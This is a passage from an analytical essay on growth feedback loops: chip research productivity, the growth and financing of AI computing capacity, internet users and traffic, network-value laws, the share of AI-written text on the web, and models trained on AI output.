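The result doesn't depend much on how Bloom and colleagues count researchers. Research effort grew 8-fold by their narrowest industry-wide measure, which puts r at about 0.86, and 352-fold at Intel and AMD alone, which puts r at about 0.6. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many people produce less than twice as many ideas. Even if this halved the effective growth in research effort, which Bloom and colleagues call an extreme adjustment, r would be only 0.9.

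Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is unsurprising for doubling a density already 32 million times the original to take more researchers than the first doubling did. In absolute terms, chip researchers have become far more productive. Dividing the 3-million-fold increase in density by the 18-fold increase in effort suggests that each researcher now adds about 170,000 times as many transistors per chip each year. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't change r, because the percentage growth rate would still fall if the number of researchers stayed fixed.

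The same calculation gives a β of 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and between 3.7 and 6.8 for wheat yields, so new ideas became harder to find much more slowly in chips.

Another objection is that companies may need more research because their rivals' inventions quickly make theirs obsolete. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) presents a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 that finds rising returns to research and much faster obsolescence. If the same is true of chips, some of the 18-fold increase went into keeping up with competitors, and β is smaller than it looks. But the study covers manufacturing in general and doesn't give a figure for chips.

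An r of 0.8 already includes the help that engineers get from computers. The exponent on A combines all the effects of denser chips on research, including faster design software and harder technical problems. Over those four decades, the harder problems had the larger effect. Ord describes the opposite extreme, in which digital researchers do all the work and each doubling of their speed halves the time until the next doubling. In the chip industry, people still had to do much of the design work, and factories did not take half as long to build with each generation of chips.

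The market loop could still raise r above 1, because research effort did not stay constant. If denser chips bring in more revenue, and companies spend some of it on research, S rises with A. At a β of 0.2, each doubling of density has to raise research effort by about 15% to keep growth exponential. A larger increase would make growth runaway. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose by an average of almost exactly 15% per doubling, but this match follows from the way Bloom and colleagues calculate β.

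Chip companies treated Moore's law as a target, as Bloom and colleagues note. They planned for density to double every two years and hired as many researchers as that took. This explains the steady growth better than the market happening to supply the right amount of money for half a century, which would be an odd coincidence. With such a target, density would follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis for as long as the companies could afford the schedule, however strong or weak the feedback from sales to research was.

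## The world's installed computing capacity

The computing capacity that buyers add in a year equals their spending times the computation they get per dollar, so the growth factors of the two multiply as well. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Multiplying 1.70 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which is also roughly the yearly growth factor of the AI capacity sold each quarter. The match is partly a coincidence, since capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment. Still, more than half of the growth seems to come from higher spending, so the source of that money matters.

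### Counting the world's computers

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López inventoried the world's information technology from 1986 to 2007. For each of 60 analogue and digital technologies, they estimated how many devices people had and multiplied that number by the capacity of a typical device. They drew on more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them for computation. They measured computing in instructions per second. For storage and communication, they counted bits as if everyone had compressed their data as tightly as possible, because otherwise a better compression program would look like a loss of information.

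| Capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase, 1986–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years | 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years | 180-fold |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years | 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12 years | 3-fold |

According to a University of Southern California press release, computing grew ten times as fast as the US economy. Even so, all the general-purpose computers of 2007 together carried out as many instructions per second as one human brain produces nerve impulses, to the nearest order of magnitude.

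Naik (2014), in research notes on the study, reports that general-purpose machines did 40% of the world's computing in 1986 but only 3% in 2007. Chips built for one kind of job did the rest. If those shares are right, total capacity grew about 200,000-fold over the period, or 79% a year. Most of the general-purpose capacity in 2007 was in people's homes and offices, with personal computers accounting for 66% of it, game consoles 25% and mobile phones 6%.

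These growth rates probably measure performance differently from Nordhaus's price-performance figures, which rely on benchmark programs rather than a count of instructions. By his measure, computation per dollar doubled about once a year in this period, faster than general-purpose capacity did. If the two measures were equivalent, the world would have spent less on computers every year, even as they spread into offices and homes. The capacity growth rates are also averages over 21 years, so they can't show whether growth was speeding up.

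### Chips sold and chips installed

Epoch AI's count starts in 2022 and covers only AI chips. Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and analysts' figures, then converts them into H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the Nvidia H100's 1,979 trillion.

Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was already running by then if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million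 if they take six.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a lower growth figure, for the capacity sold each quarter. It found that these sales grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This figure is easy to confuse with growth in the stock, which is all the capacity installed so far. Quarterly sales are a flow, the capacity buyers add in a given period. Adding up Epoch AI's sales estimates for Nvidia and Google shows how far apart the growth rates of the stock and the flow can be.

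| Nvidia and Google chips, in H100-equivalents | Third quarter of 2023 | Third quarter of 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in the quarter (flow) | 394,000 | 1,015,000 | 2.6-fold |
| Sold since the start of 2022 (stock) | 1,038,000 | 4,103,000 | 4.0-fold |

The stock quadrupled although quarterly sales less than tripled, because after the surge of 2023 one year's purchases came to three times everything sold before. (The true increase was somewhat smaller, because the estimates leave out chips from before 2022 and Google's first few quarters.) When sales growth slows, the growth of the stock therefore slows later. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its annual growth will then approach 2.5-fold.

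The 3.3-fold figure reflects growth in sales more than growth in installed capacity. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI fitted the trend to the quantities sold each quarter. The trend averages one year of extraordinary growth with slower years, and it overstates the current pace.

Growth fell from 6-fold to 2.5-fold, whereas in a runaway process it would rise. But 2023 was an unusual year to start from, because it followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Nvidia's H100 had just become available in quantity. Since then, the data have fit an ordinary but very fast exponential fairly well.

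Epoch AI also sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant, and a lull between chip generations could produce the same pattern. Capacity rises in steps because each new generation does much more per chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice the computing power, because the newer chips were stronger. Late in a generation, buyers have reason to wait for the next one, so the capacity sold levels off for a few quarters and then jumps. If a trend line ends just before a jump, growth will appear to be slowing. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next chips, called Rubin, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter. A few more quarters of data should make clear whether growth is slowing.

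Counting in H100-equivalents also understates the improvement. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. How fast a chip runs a model depends on how fast it moves data in and out of memory as well as how fast it multiplies. So growth in the useful work chips can do may not have slowed as much as chip sales have since 2023.

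### The largest data centres

The record for computing capacity at a single site has risen faster than total sales. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Meta's Prometheus had the equivalent of 760,000 by late May 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the record doubled every seven months over this period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems. Growth may have sped up, but the two datasets define a site differently, and companies can break records by putting more of their chips in one place, without buying more.

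Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, so computing per watt must have improved by about 43% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a similar figure, roughly 40%, for AI hardware.

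In November 2026 the AI data center with the largest power capacity was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The estimate could easily be off by a third, so New Carlisle may not be ahead of Colossus 2, which is listed at 946 megawatts.

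The sites now under construction would not keep power growing at the same pace. The largest one that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is 2.2 times New Carlisle's current power about eighteen months later, a doubling time of sixteen months instead of ten. But builders can put a working data centre on empty land in under two years, so someone could still start a larger one in time.

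### Where the money comes from

Installed capacity can fund its own growth. AI companies use chips to train better models and run them for customers, then spend the revenue on more chips.

Revenue has grown fast enough to make this loop plausible. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Anthropic's spending on computing followed, rising from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

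But customers don't yet pay for all of this computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which looks like more than it will earn. Investors supply the difference because they expect revenue to keep growing.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how expected revenue finances chip purchases. In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Lenders have since provided or promised nearly all of that. About $35 billion goes to a separate company that buys Google chips and leases them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt. Another $15 billion pays for five data centres.

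Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic takes more chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that is unprotected and repaid last from Anthropic's payments. Arrangements like these mean the loop can run before any revenue arrives, but it then depends on lenders continuing to expect that revenue.

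Until recently, the companies that own most of the chips could pay for them out of earnings. Analysts call these companies hyperscalers, and usually list them as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to their accounts and found that capital spending was growing 70% a year, but operating cash flow, the cash that the business brings in before investment, only 23%. On those trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

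Capital spending by the five companies overtook their operating cash flow on schedule. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion. Spending had never exceeded operating cash flow in figures going back to 2011. For three years, the companies had increased their spending faster than their income by putting a growing share of that income into data centres. They also cut share buybacks by 83%. Once all their income goes into data centres, spending can grow no faster than income unless outsiders lend or invest. The chip industry faces a similar limit, because it can't keep finding researchers by drawing a larger share of people into research.

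*五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese news report by 王, reports that in the third quarter Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than it took in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Alphabet sold shares and borrowed to cover its shortfall, some of which had causes other than investment, including a $5.2 billion fine from the European Union. The rating agency S&P expects the hyperscalers' cash flow after investment to stay negative through 2027 and to recover by 2029.

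Customers are renting the new capacity, which supports the idea of a self-reinforcing loop. In the same quarter, revenue grew by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. This evidence is weakened by the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI are large customers of all three, and some of the rent they pay comes from their investors. The same money can count as investment in an AI company, as revenue for a cloud company and then as a reason to build more data centres.

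Share prices matter more now that outside money has to fill the gap. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, their largest one-day drop since the company went public, according to 王, and Amazon's fell by almost 7% at one point after its results. Investors responded better to Microsoft, which still had cash left over. Meta's shares had dropped the week before, and Phillips (2026) thinks investors are growing wary of the spending on data centres (*Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

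A company whose share price has fallen has to sell more shares to raise the same sum, and lenders may ask for more interest. If this lasted, the loop could run backwards, with less money buying fewer chips and revenue then growing more slowly. This would take a while to show up in the capacity figures, because companies order so far ahead. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Google alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. At the end of October, Fitzgerald thought four of the hyperscalers would probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

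### What would bend the curve first

In 2026 the tightest limit has been the supply of working chips. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, so a memory shortage would hold back every manufacturer at once. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity, not because it lacked money.

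Electricity is the next limit. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt rises 40% a year, the power needed grows about 1.8-fold a year. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, in which American AI capacity rises from around 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. A tenfold rise over about five years is very fast for power companies, but it is only 1.6-fold a year. That is too slow to support 2.5-fold growth in computing capacity unless chip efficiency improves faster or more of the capacity is built outside the United States.

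People in the industry disagree about whether finance is limiting the growth of computing capacity. Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic loans that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information reports the opposite view from a panel with executives of three smaller cloud companies, that capital rather than computing is becoming the main bottleneck. Both views could be right for the companies they describe. Anthropic has Broadcom and Google to back its debts, whereas a small cloud company may have to borrow on its own credit. A gigawatt of capacity costs between $38 billion and $50 billion. The Anthropic loans were also made before the share prices fell.

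Over a few years, though, finance has to become the limit if nothing else does first, and a short calculation shows roughly when. It needs four assumptions:

- AI capital spending in 2026 is $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of gross world product. The calculation uses 1%.
- The capacity sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold.
- World output grows 3% a year, as it has recently.
- Computation per dollar improves by either 30% a year, Epoch AI's figure for the longer run, or 49%, its figure for 2023 to 2025.

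With a 30% improvement, spending has to grow by 2.5/1.30, or 1.92-fold a year. World output grows 1.03-fold a year, so AI's share of output rises by 1.92/1.03, or 1.87-fold a year. With a 49% improvement, spending grows at about its present pace of 70% a year, and the share rises 1.63-fold a year.

| AI spending as a share of world output | Years from 2026, if chips improve 30% a year | Years from 2026, if chips improve 49% a year |
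|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 7.4 | 9.4 |

The last row is impossible, so 2.5-fold growth must end by the mid-2030s. Even a 10% share seems hard to imagine, and on these assumptions the world would pass it around 2030. In the United States, where much of the building is happening, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom.

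The starting share hardly affects the dates. If AI spending is really 0.8% of world output, each date moves back by about five months. Faster economic growth also makes little difference. If world output grew 10% and chips improved 30% a year, spending would reach 10% of output only five months later. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about the leading AI companies, whose computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, they could keep up that pace only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

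Installed capacity would keep growing after spending reached its limit. If spending on AI stayed a constant share of world output, better chips and a larger economy would still raise annual sales of capacity by 34% to 53% a year. General-purpose computing capacity grew faster than that between 1986 and 2007, at 58% a year.

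## The internet: users, traffic and content

Unlike a computer, an email account is useless until somebody else has one too. Each person who joins a network gives everyone outside it a slightly better reason to join. This loop could have driven the internet's growth even if chips had stopped getting cheaper. But the number of users, the amount of data they send and the number of pages they publish have followed quite different curves, so the loop can't explain all three in the same way.

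### Users

The earliest records count connected computers, which are easier to count than people. *Internet Ascendant, Part 1*, a history, gives 28,000 in December 1987, 56,000 in October 1988 and 159,000 in October 1989. The number roughly doubled every year into the mid-1990s. The internet gained 350,000 computers in 1991, 600,000 in 1992 and 1.1 million in 1993, so each year's additions were 1.7 or 1.8 times the previous year's. That fits self-reinforcing growth, but the percentage growth rate wasn't rising and, if anything, had fallen a little since the 1980s.

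Between 10 and 20 million people were online at the end of 1994. The United Nations' telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026, or 76% of the world's population. The number of users has doubled eight or nine times in about 32 years.

The number of internet users will not double again, because that would take it to 12.6 billion, and the United Nations expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion. The number of users grew by about 3% in the past year, a rate at which doubling would take 23 years. If everyone alive went online tomorrow, the number would rise by less than a third.

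A simple logistic curve gets the ceiling on internet use right but reaches high levels of use much too early. Suppose 15 million people were online at the end of 1994, their number at first doubled every year, as the number of computers had, and the ceiling was the whole population. The curve would have reached 76% of the population early in 2005, about two decades too soon.

The logistic equation wrongly assumes that everyone still offline is equally likely to join. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Few of the two billion people offline lack network coverage, since 97% of the world's population lives within range of at least a 3G signal. Cost is a bigger obstacle. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income, compared with 1.2% worldwide. The global adoption curve is the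 sum of national curves that started at different times and rose at different speeds.

### What is one more user worth?

The best-known formula for the network effect comes from Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, a system for linking nearby computers. In a network of n people, each person can contact n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If every pair is worth the same, the value of the whole network grows roughly as n², and its value to each member grows in proportion to n.

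*Internet Ascendant* uses this rule to explain why academics, then businesses and then households joined. Academics without an email address risked missing conference announcements and new research. Businesses could reach far more customers on the internet than on any single commercial service. The essay concedes that this explanation is hard to defend, because nobody kept detailed records of who used the early internet and for what.

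In 2005 Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected to Metcalfe's rule, which says a network's value grows as the square of its membership, because most pairs of users have nothing to say to each other. If your most valuable contact is worth $1 to you, the second 50 cents, the third 33 cents and so on, a network with a thousand other members is worth about $7.50 to you, and one with a million about $14.40. The value to each member grows as the logarithm of the number of members, n, so the value of the whole network grows as n log n. When a network grows from one million members to two million, its total value quadruples under Metcalfe's rule but rises only 2.1-fold under theirs.

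They also pointed out that large networks have often refused to connect with smaller ones. Under Metcalfe's rule, owners should always be eager to connect, because joining two equally large networks would double their combined value. Under the n log n rule, joining two networks of a million members each would add only about 5%, which makes the refusals easier to understand.

In 2013 Metcalfe tested his law on Facebook, using revenue as a stand-in for value, and found that revenue had grown roughly as the square of the number of users (n). In 2015 Zhang, Liu and Xu compared four rules, including n log n and n², using data from Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent. The n² rule fitted both companies best.

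I would not put much weight on this result, because revenue measures what a company collects from advertisers and customers, not what the network is worth to its members. Both companies were also learning to make more money from each user as their user numbers rose, so the two effects are hard to separate. Wright's law of falling production costs is hard to test for the same reason. A better test would need a network that gained or lost many users because of some outside event.

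Even if Metcalfe was right, rising value doesn't mean that the number of users must keep rising. Imagine a town of 1,000 people where each member of a network gets $1 a year of value from every other member. People outside are more likely to join if they know more members, and also if joining is worth more. Both of these grow in proportion to n, so the number who join each year could be

2n²(1,000 − n) / 1,000,000

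The last bracket is the number of people still outside.

| Members | Yearly value to each member | People joining per year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $99 | 18 | 18% |
| 250 | $249 | 94 | 38% |
| 500 | $499 | 250 | 50% |
| 750 | $749 | 281 | 38% |
| 900 | $899 | 162 | 18% |
| 990 | $989 | 20 | 2% |

The percentage growth rate rises with size until half the town has joined, so growth up to that point is runaway in the strict sense. The rate then falls because the town is running out of people to persuade, even though the loop still works and membership is worth almost twice as much at 990 members as at 500. The counts of connected computers don't show even the initial rise, because their percentage growth was already steady or falling when hardly anyone was online.

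### The two years that misled investors

The number of people limits the number of internet users, but traffic has no limit as obvious, since each user can always send and receive more. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimated how much data passed over American backbones, the internet's main long-distance links. Its figures for 1990 to 1994 are precise because nearly all the traffic went over a government-funded backbone with good statistics. Private carriers then took over and published little data, so the later figures are rough.

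| December | Terabytes per month |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Internet traffic doubled about once a year until 1994. It then grew 92-fold in two years, doubling every 3.7 months, before slowing to about its earlier rate. During those two years, ordinary households were coming online and starting to use the World Wide Web. In October 1996, 73% of people online said they had used the web, up from 21% a year earlier.

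The burst ended, but people went on quoting its growth rate. They said traffic was doubling every 90 days, every 100 days or every three or four months. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko cites James Crowe, the head of the fibre network company Level 3 Communications. At a meeting about the third quarter of 2000, Crowe told financial analysts that this growth proved the supply of fibre in the United States couldn't meet demand within the next few years.

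Simple arithmetic would have shown that traffic was not doubling every three months. Six years of such growth would have multiplied it by almost 17 million. Starting from the level of late 1994, American backbones would have carried about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, at least 7,000 times the actual amount. Each of the country's 150 million internet users would have had to transfer about 5 megabits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

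Better figures were available too. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) had already put growth at about 100% a year. The origin of the 100-day version is less clear, and network engineers were still guessing about it in 2010. One of them suggested, in a thread quoted in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (Kazemi, 2010), that such figures were useful for warning managers and investors that new equipment would soon need replacing.

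The exaggeration made investments in fibre and online companies look safe. If demand was growing faster than supply, anyone who laid fibre would find customers. And if the internet grew 16-fold every year, the first company into any online market might gain an unbeatable lead, so hardly any price was too high. Odlyzko thought the myth had "surely helped inflate the current bubble in optical networking stocks". Telecommunications shares crashed in 2000, when, according to Coffman and Odlyzko, investors realised that the capacity already built or under construction greatly exceeded demand.

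A related popular belief was that users would quickly fill any new capacity, so that traffic and network building would strongly reinforce each other. The British academic network JANET provided a small test in May 1998, when it doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. Its press release reported afternoon use of over 80 megabits a second out of 90. But JANET's own statistics, which Coffman and Odlyzko checked, showed that traffic from the United States rose by less than a third and use of the link fell from about 58% of capacity to about 35%. The Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its transatlantic link later that year, and traffic jumped only briefly before returning to its usual growth of 88% a year. More capacity did bring more traffic, but much less than was needed to fill it quickly.

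### Slower and slower doublings

Coffman and Odlyzko saw reasonable arguments for traffic to keep doubling every year until 2010, as a kind of Moore's law for data, but Odlyzko's *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (2017) says that events falsified this forecast. By 2008, Odlyzko put annual growth at 50–60%, according to CircleID's *How Fast is Internet Traffic Growing?* (2008). The article objects that he saw only public data, while traffic was increasingly moving to private links. A rival estimate that included some private links put growth at 50–100%.

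The research firm TeleGeography has the longest comparable record, but only for traffic that crosses borders. Growth in that traffic slowed from 39% in 2011 to 35% in 2012 (Cablefax, *Bad news good news for global internet capacity*). It averaged 30% a year from 2018 to 2022 (Digitalisation World, *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*). The latest figure is 24% a year from 2022 to 2026 (Brodsky, 2026, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*).

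ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) estimates that all traffic to and from users has grown since 2021 by 16% a year on fixed networks and 19% a year on mobile networks. The table shows the doubling times at these rates.

| Period | Traffic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | US backbones | 100% | 1 year |
| 1994–1996 | US backbones | 860% | 3.7 months |
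| 1996–2000 | US backbones | 90–120% | 11–13 months |
| 2008 | Odlyzko's estimate | 50–60% | 1.5–1.7 years |
| 2012 | International | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 2018–2022 | International | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 2022–2026 | International | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 2021–2025 | Mobile, worldwide | 19% | 4.0 years |
| 2021–2025 | Fixed, worldwide | 16% | 4.7 years |

The rows don't all measure the same thing, and international traffic may well grow faster than total traffic. But the growth rate also falls within TeleGeography's series, so the slowdown isn't just a result of switching sources.

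Other recent measurements are close to ITU's. DE-CIX's *Global data traffic volume hits record-breaking 79 exabytes at Internet Exchanges* (2026) reports that traffic grew 16% in 2025 at the exchanges the company runs, where networks exchange data with one another. Cloudflare (2025), whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, saw traffic grow 19% in 2025 and 17% in 2024, not counting bots. Cloudflare compares each year's traffic with a week in mid-January, and in 2025 most of the growth came after mid-August, so its figure is not a steady annual rate.

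Each of these sources covers only part of the network, and official statistics also have large gaps. Only 29% of countries report fixed traffic and 37% report mobile traffic, according to ITU, which estimates the rest.

Part of the slowdown comes from the number of users levelling off. Fixed and mobile networks carried 8.8 zettabytes (8.8 billion terabytes) in 2025, or about 4 gigabytes a day for each of the 6.1 billion users. The number of users is growing about 3% a year and traffic about 16%, so traffic per user is growing about 12%.

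It is less clear why traffic isn't growing faster. Odlyzko found the slowdown puzzling in 2015, since broadcast television alone could have supplied far more video than the internet carried, and networks had plenty of room for it. His best explanation is that the volume of data differs from its value, so the internet can become more valuable without carrying much more data. People willingly paid high prices for text messages, which contain almost no data, but much less per bit for video. They also moved to phones with small screens, limited batteries and data caps.

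AI hasn't changed this yet. Brodsky writes that operators of international backbones have seen no large surge in traffic from it, and cites a study by the company AppLogic that found AI traffic negligible next to video and social media. The study also found AI traffic growing by 90% a year on fixed networks. Even if AI already made up 1% of traffic and kept growing at that pace while everything else grew 16% a year, it would take about nine years to match the rest.

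Bots can make most of the requests online and still account for little of the data, because an hour of video contains thousands of times as much data as a page of text. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of requests for web pages to bots in June 2026. The French company Thales puts the share of bot traffic at 53% and thinks bots overtook people in 2023. Bots are hard to count, though, because some imitate human browsing well enough to get past the filters.

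### Pages that people and machines write

Nobody knows how much the internet contains. The number of .com addresses gives some idea of its early growth, rising from 1,151 in 1990 to over 60,000 in 1994, which means it doubled every eight or nine months. Today researchers mostly rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected over 300 billion pages in 18 years and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The archive's size depends on how many pages its operators choose to collect, so researchers can't use it to measure how fast the web is growing, but they can use it to study what the pages are like, including how many contain text written by AI.

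The most careful estimate, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is that about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. The study used software to detect AI text in a sample of 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026, then corrected for the software's errors. Pages from before 2022 helped to show how often the software wrongly flags human writing, and texts of known origin showed how often it misses AI writing.

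Other studies give very different numbers:

| Study | What it counts | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in August 2026, any language | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages in July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles since early 2025 | About 50% |

Much of the difference is between stock and flow, as with AI chips. Most of the web is old, so AI's share of new pages is much higher than its share of all pages. Pew's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows this within a single study.

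The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain. Both studies used Common Crawl and the same main detector. Language can't be the reason, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Pew looked for "significant signs" of AI authorship and didn't adjust for the detector's errors, so the gap probably comes mainly from what each study counted and how it corrected for errors. Neither study is much use for judging text that a person and an AI wrote together. UTS (2026), an Australian university, warns that so many people now write this way that it is hard to state the share of AI text on any page with confidence.

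Visokay and colleagues describe the rise as accelerating, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. Working back from those rates gives a share of roughly 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025. The share doubled about every nine or ten months in the first period and about every 17 months in the second. The yearly additions grew while the percentage growth rate fell, as happened with world population after the 1960s. Even at a steady 8.1 points a year, the share would reach 100% by about 2036.

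AI's share of new articles seems to have stopped growing. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, found that the share jumped to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near half since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that the sample covers only English articles and lists of at least 100 words. If AI's share of new pages of every kind had levelled off at 50%, its share of the whole web should be rising more slowly as it gets closer to 50%. It is rising faster, so AI is probably still spreading among other kinds of page, such as small-business sites. This fits Visokay and colleagues' finding that AI text appears on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites but only 11.6% of pages on the most-linked ones, such as the Internet Archive.

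Either way, the web is far from the 90% that a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, expected by 2026.

### AI reading what AI wrote

AI developers train language models on web pages, and people use the models to write more web pages. This loop could reinforce itself if the added text produced better models, which people then used to write even more. But a model's output mostly rearranges what it learned, so training on that output may add little and could make later models worse.

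Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested the harmful case in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Each generation lost some of the rarer features of the original text, and later ones wrote nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each round's training data.

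The web is more like the milder version, since human pages remain when AI pages are added. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's errors level off when AI text is added to the human text in its training data instead of replacing it. Developers can also filter out poor pages or use copies of the web from before 2022. A collapse therefore looks unlikely, but that doesn't make the loop a source of growth.

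A shortage of new human text is the more serious limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would have used all of it some time between 2026 and 2032. People don't write new text nearly fast enough to keep up with training sets, which have multiplied in size every few years. Developers can get around the limit by using private data, training on images and video, or having models generate mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. These checks add information that the model didn't have, unlike ordinary AI-written web pages.

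AI's use of the web may also reduce the supply of human writing. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that AI training accounted for 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. People who get an answer from a chatbot have less reason to visit the site it came from, and human visits to some of the most heavily crawled kinds of site have fallen by as much as 40% in under a year. If fewer visitors mean less money for writers, AI's success reduces the human writing it learns from, which makes this a balancing loop.

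Cloudflare sells tools that block crawlers or charge them, so it has a financial interest in this account. Falling visits also don't prove that people are writing less. Publishers have signed more than 50 licensing deals with AI companies since 2023, but Weiss and colleagues think those payments are unlikely to replace everything publishers have lost.

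## AI systems doing AI research, and what a loop needs to run away

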